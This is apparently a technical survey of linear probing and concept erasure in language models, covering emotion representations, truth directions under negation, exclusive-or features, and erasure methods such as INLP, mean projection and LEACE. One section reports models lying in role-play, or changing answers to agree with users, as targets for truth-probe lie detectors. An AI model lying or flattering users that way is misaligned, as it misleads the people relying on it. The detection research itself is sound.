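where the constant does not depend on n. With σ fixed, only the first term changes the relative scores, and it is proportional to μ. If the model's scores were exactly linear in its activations and its predictions exactly normal, the halfway point of the straight line would give a normal distribution with mean 500 and the correct spread. One of these conditions must fail in Llama. The model rescales its activations before the output layer, which breaks the first, and its predictions only approximate a normal distribution.

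### Twenty-eight emotions

Emotions have neither a single order nor clear boundaries. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, studied them in seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They also merged the 28 labels into seven families and into four classes (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral). They asked each model to identify the emotion in a comment and recorded the activation at the last position of the prompt.

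They analysed the activations with clustering, which does not use the labels, and with linear probes, which are trained on them. The ranges cover the seven models.

| Labels | Clusters needed for 95% of the best match with the labels | Macro F1 of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 13–17 | 0.36–0.40 |
| 7 | 3–6 | 0.51–0.56 |
| 4 | 2–4 | 0.62–0.65 |

The largest difference between the clusters was mostly between positive and negative comments. In every model, the points formed the most distinct groups when the algorithm divided them into two, and these groups separated positive from negative comments with a balanced accuracy of 78% to 84%. Even the best clusterings matched the 28 labels poorly, scoring 0.17 to 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Comments with different emotions were about twice as likely to share a cluster if the emotions belonged to the same family.

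The probes show that finer distinctions are also present. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so grief, with 39 comments, counts as much as neutral, with 12,823. A probe that always predicted "neutral" would score about 0.02 on the 28 labels. Clustering and probing can disagree because clustering relies on distances, which depend mostly on the directions with the most variance, while a probe can put large weights on directions that vary little.

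Probe scores usually fall as classes are added, so the lower scores with more labels do not show that the models encode fine emotions less well. Iyer and colleagues did not test individual pairs such as fear and nervousness, so some pairs may be inseparable. They also ran no interventions, so their results do not show which distinctions affect what the models write.

The 28 class means can span at most 27 dimensions, and their estimated effective rank was about 8 to 12, so the positive–negative split is only part of their arrangement. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the dimensions' shares of the variance. It equals 27 if all 27 dimensions have equal variance and 1 if a single dimension has all of it.

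This figure is not comparable with the 4 to 10 dimensions for part-of-speech tags. Effective rank gives little weight to low-variance directions, even if a probe relies on them. It can also be too high, because a class mean estimated from 39 comments is noisy, and noise adds variance in many directions. Limiting the rank of the 28-label probe and measuring macro F1 at each rank would give a more comparable count. Macro F1 weights all labels equally, so the count would also reflect the rare emotions.

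## Two-class concepts that need more than one direction

A label with two values can cover more than two clusters of representations. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Spain" are both true, but a language model may represent affirmative and negated true statements in separate clusters. A linear probe trained on one kind of statement can then fail on the other. One direction may still separate true from false statements of both kinds, but finding it requires training data of both kinds.

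### A truth direction that sometimes transfers

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark mainly investigate whether language models have a single direction for truth. They collected sets of simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", with one topic and form per set. They then compared the directions along which true and false statements separate in LLaMA-2 models.

The directions that separate true from false statements were often similar across sets of statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction along which statements about cities vary most also separated true from false statements in several other sets. But in one of the middle layers, the direction that separated true from false city statements was roughly perpendicular to the one for their negations. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model and the same in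 the 70B model.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature, such as close association, interferes with truth. The close association between Beijing and China goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on affirmative statements (those without "not") can therefore use both association and truth. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text also reversed its relation to truth, with a correlation of 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations.

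Training probes on statements together with their opposites makes association less useful, and it improved accuracy on other datasets. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models, although the two tasks have little in common.

The effect on steering was mixed. On the earlier scale, where 1 means the model confidently treats false statements as true, adding negated city statements raised the difference-of-means score in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.77 to 0.85, but adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26.

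### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, measured the two components separately. They used affirmative and negated statements on six topics and modelled each activation in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B as

h = m + y g + y s p.

Here m is the topic's average, y is +1 for true and −1 for false, and s is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The vectors g and p both point from false to true in affirmative statements, but in negated statements g still does and p points from true to false. On topics left out of the fitting, g classified both kinds of statement well, while p was wrong about almost every negated statement.

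Suppose that g = (1, 0), p = (0, 1) and m is zero. The label "true" then covers two of four clusters:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negated | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe fitted only to the affirmative statements points along g + p, or (1, 1). The average true negated statement lies at g − p, so its score is

(g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|² = 0.

The average false negated statement also scores zero, so the probe can do no better than chance. The table uses data with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.6) added in every direction.

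| Direction | Accuracy on affirmative | Accuracy on negated |
|---|---|---|
| g + p, fitted to affirmative statements | 99.1% | 50% |
| g − p, fitted to negated statements | 50% | 99.1% |
| g, fitted to both | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| g + p or g − p, depending on the statement | 99.1% | 99.1% |

One direction therefore works for both kinds of statement, but somewhat less accurately on each. The classifier in the last row is not a linear probe, because it must first determine whether the statement is negated. Bürger and colleagues note that using both vectors could raise accuracy, but only with a reliable estimate of whether the statement is negated.

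Bürger and colleagues also counted the main directions of truth-related variation. They found one for affirmative statements and a second when they added negated statements. Together these two directions explained over 60% of the truth-related variance and lay close to g and p. Statements with "and" or "or" added no significant third direction, and true and false number comparisons separated only along g. But after the researchers projected out both g and p, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements, so other directions also track truth within a single topic.

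Their lie detector combines the score along g with a score that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, so the threshold can differ between the two kinds of statement. They compared it with logistic regression trained on both kinds.

| Test | Lie detector | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% |
| Lies in role-playing scenarios | 95% | 79% |

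The detector also multiplies the score along g by the square root of the statement's length in tokens. For statements of a given length, it is still a weighted sum of the activations, so it uses one direction, as logistic regression does. Its advantage must therefore come from a better choice of direction and threshold. The last row is also the least certain, because it covers only 104 replies, which one of the researchers sorted by hand.

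### The balance changes with depth

If p is longer than g, the score |g|² − |p|² is negative, and a probe fitted to affirmative statements labels true negated statements false and false ones true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By layer 8, probes trained on statements about cities classified new ones almost perfectly, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, which means they ranked almost all the false statements above the true ones.

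At layer 7, p explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and g about 9%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, p and g each explained about 33%. By layer 16, g explained more than p. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a transition inside the model. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were first opposite, then perpendicular and finally aligned.

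In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) reports a clear reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, which makes p about 1.6 times as long as g if the two are perpendicular. The general direction still reached 0.954 on negated statements, so one direction still worked despite the reversal.

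Vicidomini also argues that truth takes up more dimensions when the statements are varied. On a mix of two datasets, a single axis, the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired true and false statements, scored 0.638, while a "full" logistic probe scored 0.841. Like Nabi's "full" probe, this one uses only one direction, so the gap shows that the axis was not the best direction for classifying the statements. It does not measure how many dimensions truth takes up.

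### The exclusive-or of two features

The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no features is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". A commenter in a forum discussion of *Truth is Universal* pointed out that p corresponds to the exclusive-or of "true" and "negated". For the city statements, this is "yes" exactly when the city is in the country named. A model could therefore represent p by retrieving a fact about the city, without computing an exclusive-or. In reply, Bürger could not rule out that g is itself a combination of other features.

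For most pairs of features, the exclusive-or has no such natural meaning. If each feature has its own direction and nothing else depends on them, the four combinations of their values form a parallelogram. Then no hyperplane can separate one diagonal pair from the other, as with the square of French and English texts. A linear probe can read the exclusive-or only if the network has a third direction that depends on the combination.

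Experiments on LLaMA-2-13B in 2024 found such directions even for combinations with no obvious use. The test set contained the city statements and their negations, with "Alice:" in front of half the pairs and "Bob:" in front of the others. Linear probes at layer 14 read the exclusive-or of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. But the exclusive-or was faint, becoming visible only from the sixth-greatest direction of variation onwards, while "not" appeared along the greatest and "Alice" along the third.

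Other attempts gave weaker results. In another language model, probes on Amazon reviews classified the added name and the review's sentiment with over 90% accuracy each, but reached at most 75% on their exclusive-or. This isn't evidence of a third direction, because a hyperplane can classify three of a square's four corners correctly, which is 75%, without one. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, probes for the exclusive-or exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at training step 16,000.

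The discussion of these results produced several explanations:

- **Chance.** A high-dimensional network might contain such directions by accident. A copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights did not reproduce the results, which counts against this. But random ReLU layers with skip connections did make exclusive-ors readable in a synthetic test, provided the input contained redundant copies of each feature.
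- **Interference.** Two features may share neurons or attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The presence of one feature then slightly changes how the network writes the other, and a probe can amplify a small but consistent change.
- **A by-product of another computation.** Suppose the network stores "both a and b" along a separate direction. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the exclusive-or equals a + b − 2(a and b), which is a weighted sum.
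- **Usefulness.** With separate directions for a, b and their exclusive-or, the four combinations form a tetrahedron, so later layers can read any yes-or-no function of a and b linearly.

The directions would be faint if they came from interference or were by-products. Usefulness does not explain why a model would compute combinations it never needs, unless it computes many in advance because it lacks information about which ones it will need.

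A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that linear probes need at least 2^(n/2) dimensions to read the exclusive-or of every subset of n independent features, counting the probe's constant as one dimension. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this could therefore be possible for at most 24 features.

Probes can also fail on new data because of readable exclusive-ors. Suppose a truth probe is trained on texts that all start with "Alice:". In these texts, truth and the exclusive-or of truth and "Alice" always predict each other, so the probe uses both directions, just as the affirmative probe uses g + p. If the two components are equally long, the probe can only guess on texts that start with "Bob:". If the exclusive-or component is a third as long, accuracy in the noisy example above falls only from 96% to 92%. In LLaMA-2-13B, truth probes transferred well from Alice to Bob but less well from affirmative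 to negated statements.

### One direction with varied data, or a subspace?

Several results support training one probe on varied data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% accuracy on other datasets, while those trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a shared direction might form. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so recognising them helps a model predict the text that follows. A one-layer transformer trained on artificial data first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false statements linearly.

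The broadest test of transfer is in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which probed Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but almost entirely failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as a lie. A single probe trained on all five kinds of truth and both kinds of lying worked well on all of them.

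For the second kind of lying, the joint probe has to score true statements high in ordinary prompts and low when the prompt asks for dishonesty, so it cannot rely on literal truth alone. The required score is an exclusive-or of truth and prompt type, which means the model must have a direction that depends on both.

A successful joint probe is also weaker evidence for a shared truth direction than it seems. For each of k domains, let δ_i be the difference between the average true and false representations. If these k vectors are linearly independent, the equations

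w·δ_i = 1, for i = 1, …, k,

always have a solution w. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so a direction that points from false to true in every domain will almost always exist, even if the domains have nothing in common. But it may not separate them well. If the k differences are perpendicular and equally long, and the noise is the same in all directions, the best joint direction reduces the separation in each domain by a factor of √k. With two domains, this is the fall from 99.1% to 95.2% accuracy in the earlier table. With ten, accuracy would be 77%.

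Ying and colleagues' joint probe did about as well as the best individual probes. Either the domains share a component, or the classes within each domain are so widely separated that a shared direction loses little accuracy. Testing on a domain left out of training is a better way to distinguish these explanations, but the evidence from such tests is mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found strong transfer between logical forms of a statement but weaker transfer to question-answering benchmarks.

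Poulis and colleagues found that probes failed on statements that require counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on lists of five cities. Even a probe trained on the five-city lists reached only about 0.75, so the problem may be less the truth direction than that the model has not worked out which statements are true, in which case no direction could separate them from the false ones.

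The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. Adding "Is the following correct?" produced directions with a low cosine similarity to those for bare statements. With the question, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts about cities, which they had not done without it.

Ying and colleagues conclude that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist. They found several perpendicular directions that each worked across all domains. After projecting out these directions and some that were partly shared, they found others that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. Both sides of the debate can therefore be right, because one direction can classify every domain in the training data even though the differences between true and false span several dimensions.

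Ying and colleagues could also predict transfer between domains from the two probes' weight vectors w_A and w_B. They used a cosine that takes into account the covariance Σ of the test data:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is unsurprising, because a probe that gives nearly the same scores as one that classifies the test data well must also do well. An engineer comparing probes can use this correlation in place of the ordinary cosine.

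### Neither true nor false

A two-class truth probe can only label a statement true or false, even when the model knows nothing about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) therefore add a third class, "neither", for statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. They report that a two-class probe often confidently classifies such statements as true or false.

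This can happen even if the probe separates its own two classes very well. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and "neither" statements (0.75, 2). A probe with the score 4h₁, where h₁ is the first coordinate, gives the average true statement a 98% probability of being true. It gives the average "neither" statement 95%, because it ignores the second coordinate, which sets these statements apart. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a probability near 50% would also be ambiguous, because the model might lack the knowledge or the probe might be unable to read it.

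A third class does not always need a second dimension. If "neither" statements lay halfway between true and false ones, one direction would be enough to separate the three classes, but a yes-or-no probe for "neither" would fail, as the probe for the middle of three topics on a line did. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train three one-vs-rest probes, for "true", "false" and "neither", and combine their scores with softmax. They use every token because the relevant information may not reach the last one.

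Across 16 language models, the signal for "neither" was distinct from those for true and false, which suggests that the three classes do not lie on a line. But the "neither" statements used invented names, so a probe could instead be recognising them by their unfamiliar words.

They also conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. This does not follow from the directions of the "true" and "false" probes alone. If the three class means form an equilateral triangle and the noise is the same in all directions, the two probe directions are 120 degrees apart instead of opposite, even though the arrangement is symmetric.

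Researchers who keep two classes have to decide which class "neither" statements belong in. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe to separate "true" from "not true" and measures how far its boundary moves when the definition of truth changes. In the numerical example, the difference-of-means direction between true and false statements is (1, 0). If the second class contains equal numbers of false and "neither" statements, the direction turns by 42 degrees and becomes proportional to (1.125, −1), although the representations have not changed.

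## Removing a concept by projection

A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the classes have the same mean representation. Removing one direction is therefore enough to hide a two-class concept from linear classifiers, and hiding a K-class concept requires removing at most K − 1. For two classes, the direction to remove is the difference between the class means, which is often not the direction a probe uses. Methods that remove a probe's direction have to do so many times, with a new probe each time, and the extra damage to the representation can change conclusions about what a model relies on.

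### The equal-means theorem

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved this result for every convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several scores never exceeds the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, squared error and the loss of a support vector machine are all convex.

Suppose every class has the same mean m. A linear classifier gives a representation x the scores w_j·x + b_j. Because the loss is convex in the scores, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average scores, w_j·m + b_j. These average scores are the same for every class, so a classifier that ignores x and always outputs them does at least as well.

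For the other direction, start with a softmax probe whose weights are zero and whose constants give each class k its share of the data, π_k. This is the best constant guess. The slope of the average cross-entropy with respect to the weights for class k is

π_k(m − m_k),

where m_k is the mean of class k and m is the overall mean. If any class mean differs from m, its slope is not zero, so a small change to the weights lowers the loss. A constant guess can therefore be the best linear classifier only if all the means are equal.

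The theorem concerns loss, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose class A has nine points at 1 and one at −9, and class B has nine at −1 and one at 9. Both means are zero, so logistic regression gives the feature zero weight, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the points correctly. This example relies on extreme outliers, but it is a reason to check accuracy as well as means after an erasure.

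### Counting the directions

A linear map P, followed by adding a constant, moves the mean of class k to Pm_k plus that constant. The new means are equal exactly when

P(m_k − m) = 0 for every class k.

P therefore has to remove the whole subspace spanned by the deviations m_k − m. Its dimension is the rank of the between-class scatter matrix, which is one for two classes with different means and at most K − 1 for K classes. The count depends on how the means are arranged, as earlier examples show:

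| Labels | Directions to remove |
|---|---|
| Three topics whose means form a triangle | 2 |
| Three topics whose means lie on a line | 1 |
| Four text classes at the corners of a square | 2 |
| Four text classes at the corners of a tetrahedron | 3 |
| 1,024 combinations of ten additive attributes | 10 |
| Exclusive-or of the square's two attributes | 0 |

The last row is zero because both classes of the exclusive-or already have their mean at the centre of the square. A nonlinear classifier can still predict that label perfectly, so linear erasure does not protect against it.

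Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues (2021) studied a weaker goal, preventing a hyperplane from separating two classes perfectly. They considered points with several yes-or-no properties, each of which a hyperplane can separate. If the points are in general position and every combination of properties occurs, one projection can make one property no longer perfectly separable while keeping all the others separable. If a combination is missing, such a projection may not exist. This goal falls far short of linear erasure because a classifier might still make only one mistake after the projection.

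In research on image generators, "concept erasure" usually means instead that a model is stopped from drawing a given object or style. For example, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do this by editing the model's weights in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

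1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project the representations away from the classifier's weight vector, or from all its rows of weights if it has several. The classifier now gives every input the same scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common class.

The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors that get a weighted sum of zero from every row of weights.

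The correlated-Gaussian example shows why one round is not enough. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the best classifier uses the Fisher direction, proportional to (1, −0.8). Projecting it out leaves the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 1). Along that direction the projected means are 0.8 and −0.8, and the variance within each class is

0.8² + 1² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.92,

so the standard deviation is about 1.71. Each mean is 0.47 standard deviations from the midpoint, and a new classifier still gets 68% right. A second round removes the only direction left, along with everything else the representation contained. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), brings accuracy down to 50% in one step.

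In more dimensions INLP can take many more rounds. Let S be the covariance within the classes and Δ the difference of means. If every round removes the exact Fisher direction, the directions removed in n rounds span the same subspace as

S⁻¹Δ, S⁻²Δ, …, S⁻ⁿΔ.

The class means coincide only when this subspace contains Δ. That takes one round for each distinct eigenvalue of S that has an eigenvector along which the means differ. If all d eigenvalues are distinct and the means differ along every eigenvector, exact erasure takes d rounds and removes the entire representation. In practice, INLP avoids this by stopping once the probe's accuracy is close to chance.

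Another problem is that Ravfogel and colleagues used support vector machines, whose weights depend mainly on the examples near the boundary between the classes. Projecting out those weights can therefore leave most examples of the two classes separated.

### Mean projection

Mean projection removes the difference between class means directly. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compute the average representation of each class, subtract one average from the other, and project every representation onto the subspace orthogonal to this difference. With K classes, they remove K − 1 differences between means.

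They point out that a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its class, so that a classifier still gets many examples right after the projection. This is consistent with the theorem, because its guarantee is about loss, not accuracy. As an alternative, they replace each mean with a Tukey median, a central point that has many examples on every side. This guarantees at least a certain number of misclassifications, but the median takes a lot of computation to find in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend the mean.

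### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also makes the class means equal, but changes the representations as little as possible. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m).

W, the inverse square root of the covariance of all the representations together, whitens them, so that their variance is 1 in every direction. P projects onto the subspace spanned by the whitened deviations W(m_k − m), and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The calculation has three steps:

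1. Subtract the overall mean m from x and whiten the result.
2. Keep only the part that lies in the subspace of the whitened deviations.
3. Reverse the whitening and subtract this part from x.

With two classes, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [f·(x − m) / f·Δ] Δ,

where f is the Fisher direction. LEACE therefore uses the Fisher direction to measure how far to move a representation, and moves it along the difference of means. Such a projection is called oblique, because it does not take the shortest path to the surface on which the points end up.

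Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear map plus a constant can equalise the means with a smaller average squared change. This holds for ordinary distance and for distances that weight directions differently.

The table compares the methods on the correlated Gaussians. The last column is the average squared distance that the points move.

| Method | What becomes of (x₁, x₂) | Accuracy left | Average squared change |
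|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | Only the part along (0.8, 1) | 68% | 0.83 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 50% | 1.36 |

Mean projection and LEACE keep the same information, the value of x₂, but LEACE also uses x₂ to restore the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts. In the three-topic example, mean projection with the overall mean left in place turns the sport text at (5, 2, 6) into (2, 2, 6). LEACE turns it into (3.2, 2, 6) because it uses the third number, which is correlated with the first, to fill in the first.

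The effect of this restoration depends on how the projected representations are used. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that two projections which remove the same subspace lead to identical predictions after a new linear classifier is fitted without regularisation, because the classifier can compensate for any difference between them. The projections usually give different results if the later layers stay fixed or if the new classifier is fitted with a penalty on large weights.

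An oblique projection can also make vectors longer. In early experiments by Belrose and colleagues, activations at some layers grew until the network's outputs were no longer valid numbers. They solved this by mixing LEACE with a perpendicular projection wherever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance.

### Gender in word embeddings

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They took 7,500 words with a strong male association and 7,500 with a strong female one, plus neutral words. At first, a linear classifier distinguished the male and female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85%.

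They concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. But by the equal-means theorem, one direction is always enough to erase a two-class label linearly. The large number therefore describes the sequence of classifiers that INLP happened to train, rather than the number of directions needed to erase gender.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds, while mean projection needed one. A nonlinear classifier still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection, so neither method hides gender from more powerful classifiers.

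INLP scored better than mean projection on some measures of side effects, but the improvements came from removing dimensions in general and had nothing to do with gender. After INLP, the similarities between word vectors agreed better with a standard set of similarity ratings (a correlation of 0.489, against 0.373 for mean projection), and two of three tests for gender bias showed less bias. Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained the same improvements by adding random projections after mean projection.

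Removing a single direction can be useful in practice. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised it to 0.158. Erasure equalises the average representations of men and women over the whole dataset, but gender can remain readable within a single profession, as Ravfogel and colleagues had warned.

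### Amnesic probing

A probe can show that a representation contains a property without showing that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the representation and measuring how much worse the model performs. They used INLP to remove properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how well BERT predicted words.

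They added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions to measure the harm from losing dimensions. The second gives the model back the true labels and retrains its final step. If performance recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the damage.

The table gives their results for words that BERT could see in its input. BERT predicted these words with 94% accuracy before any removal. Its representations have 768 dimensions.

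| Property | K − 1 | Directions INLP removed | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 40 | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 44 | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 11 | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 18 | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 1 | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 1 | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

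Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses the first four properties to predict words but does not use phrase boundaries at this layer, even though a probe identifies the boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy. The conclusion about phrase boundaries is the safer one, because INLP removed 22 to 36 directions when one would have been enough, and this still did not harm word prediction.

The conclusions about the other properties are less secure. Ranking the properties by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions INLP removed, so the damage ranking could partly reflect how much INLP deleted. When a method removes too much, a researcher can mistake the loss of unrelated information for an effect of removing the property under study.

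### The same experiment with fewer directions

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical relations, 765 for fine-grained parts of speech and 240 for coarse-grained ones. Mean projection and LEACE removed one direction per class, and for K classes these directions span at most K − 1 dimensions.

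| Accuracy at predicting words | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many directions as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

The choice of method changes both the size and the order of the effects. Results from INLP suggest that removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy by 85 points and that these relations matter most. With LEACE, the drop is 7 points, and fine-grained parts of speech matter more. Mean projection gives the same order as LEACE.

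For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than INLP, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link there. But their random control removed too much, because 779 random directions almost certainly span the whole 768-dimensional space and leave nothing for BERT to use. INLP's directions overlap and remove much less. In a second experiment, where BERT predicted hidden words, removing 738 INLP directions lowered the rank of the representations by only 425. A fair control would remove as many dimensions as INLP actually does.

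The random controls for mean projection and LEACE have the opposite weakness. They match the number of dimensions but change the representations much less. With hidden words, the average cosine similarity between the original and changed representations was 0.97 after removing 41 random directions, compared with 0.81 for mean projection and 0.89 for LEACE. Differences between class means can contain much more of the variance than random directions do. A stricter control would remove directions that contain as much variance as those differences but are unrelated to grammar.

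The control that returns the labels supports the newer methods more directly. After retraining with the labels, mean projection and LEACE both reached between 96.6% and 96.8% accuracy on all three properties. INLP reached only 87.1% on grammatical relations, so it had also removed information that the labels could not replace.

### Which layer matters

The method of removal can also change which layer seems important. Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time and measured the effect on its word predictions. INLP removed 18 directions in each of 20 rounds, or 360 dimensions in all, nearly half of the total, while LEACE removed 17 (K − 1). After INLP, a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always choosing the most common one.

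INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. The damage INLP did at layer 6 is hard to attribute to part of speech, because INLP also removed hundreds of other dimensions.

However, a small effect at an early layer does not show that the model does not use the information there. LEACE removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and the later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to recover the part of speech from what remains, including the nearby words. Layer 11 has almost no layers after it that could do this.

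### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing deals with such repairs by erasing the concept at every layer. Erasing it at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so Belrose and colleagues fit the erasers in order:

1. Run the labelled text up to the input of the first layer and fit LEACE there.
2. Apply it and pass the changed activations through the layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE on the activations that come out, and continue to the last layer.

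They scrubbed part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia language models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million to test them. A tagging program supplied the labels. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column shows spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes the same kind of subspace as LEACE but with a perpendicular projection.

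| Model | No change | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE more than doubled the loss in every model, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension barely changed it. Belrose and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They add that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of this information. SAL also lacks LEACE's constant term, which keeps the overall mean in place, so part of the difference between their results may come from SAL shifting the mean.

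LEACE may overestimate the importance of part of speech too. A predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66 on Pythia's test text, and three of the four scrubbed Pythia models had a higher loss. Losing part of speech cannot by itself explain this, because a model without it could still predict from token frequencies. The erasure probably moved the activations to values unlike those the later layers were trained on.

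### Removing three or four dimensions

Hernandez and Andreas removed much less and looked for a narrower effect. They used their rank-limited probes to find the smallest subspaces of BERT's last layer that distinguish the verb tags from one another (three dimensions) and the noun tags from one another (four dimensions). They then projected out each subspace and tested whether BERT could still make subjects and verbs agree.

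In test sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb. Either the subject or the verb was hidden, and BERT had to assign a higher probability to the correct form, such as "author", than to the incorrect one, "authors".

Removing the noun subspace greatly reduced BERT's confidence in the correct form of the subject but barely changed its predictions of verb form. Removing the verb subspace did the reverse. Each removal is therefore a control for the other, so a general loss of dimensions cannot explain the pattern.

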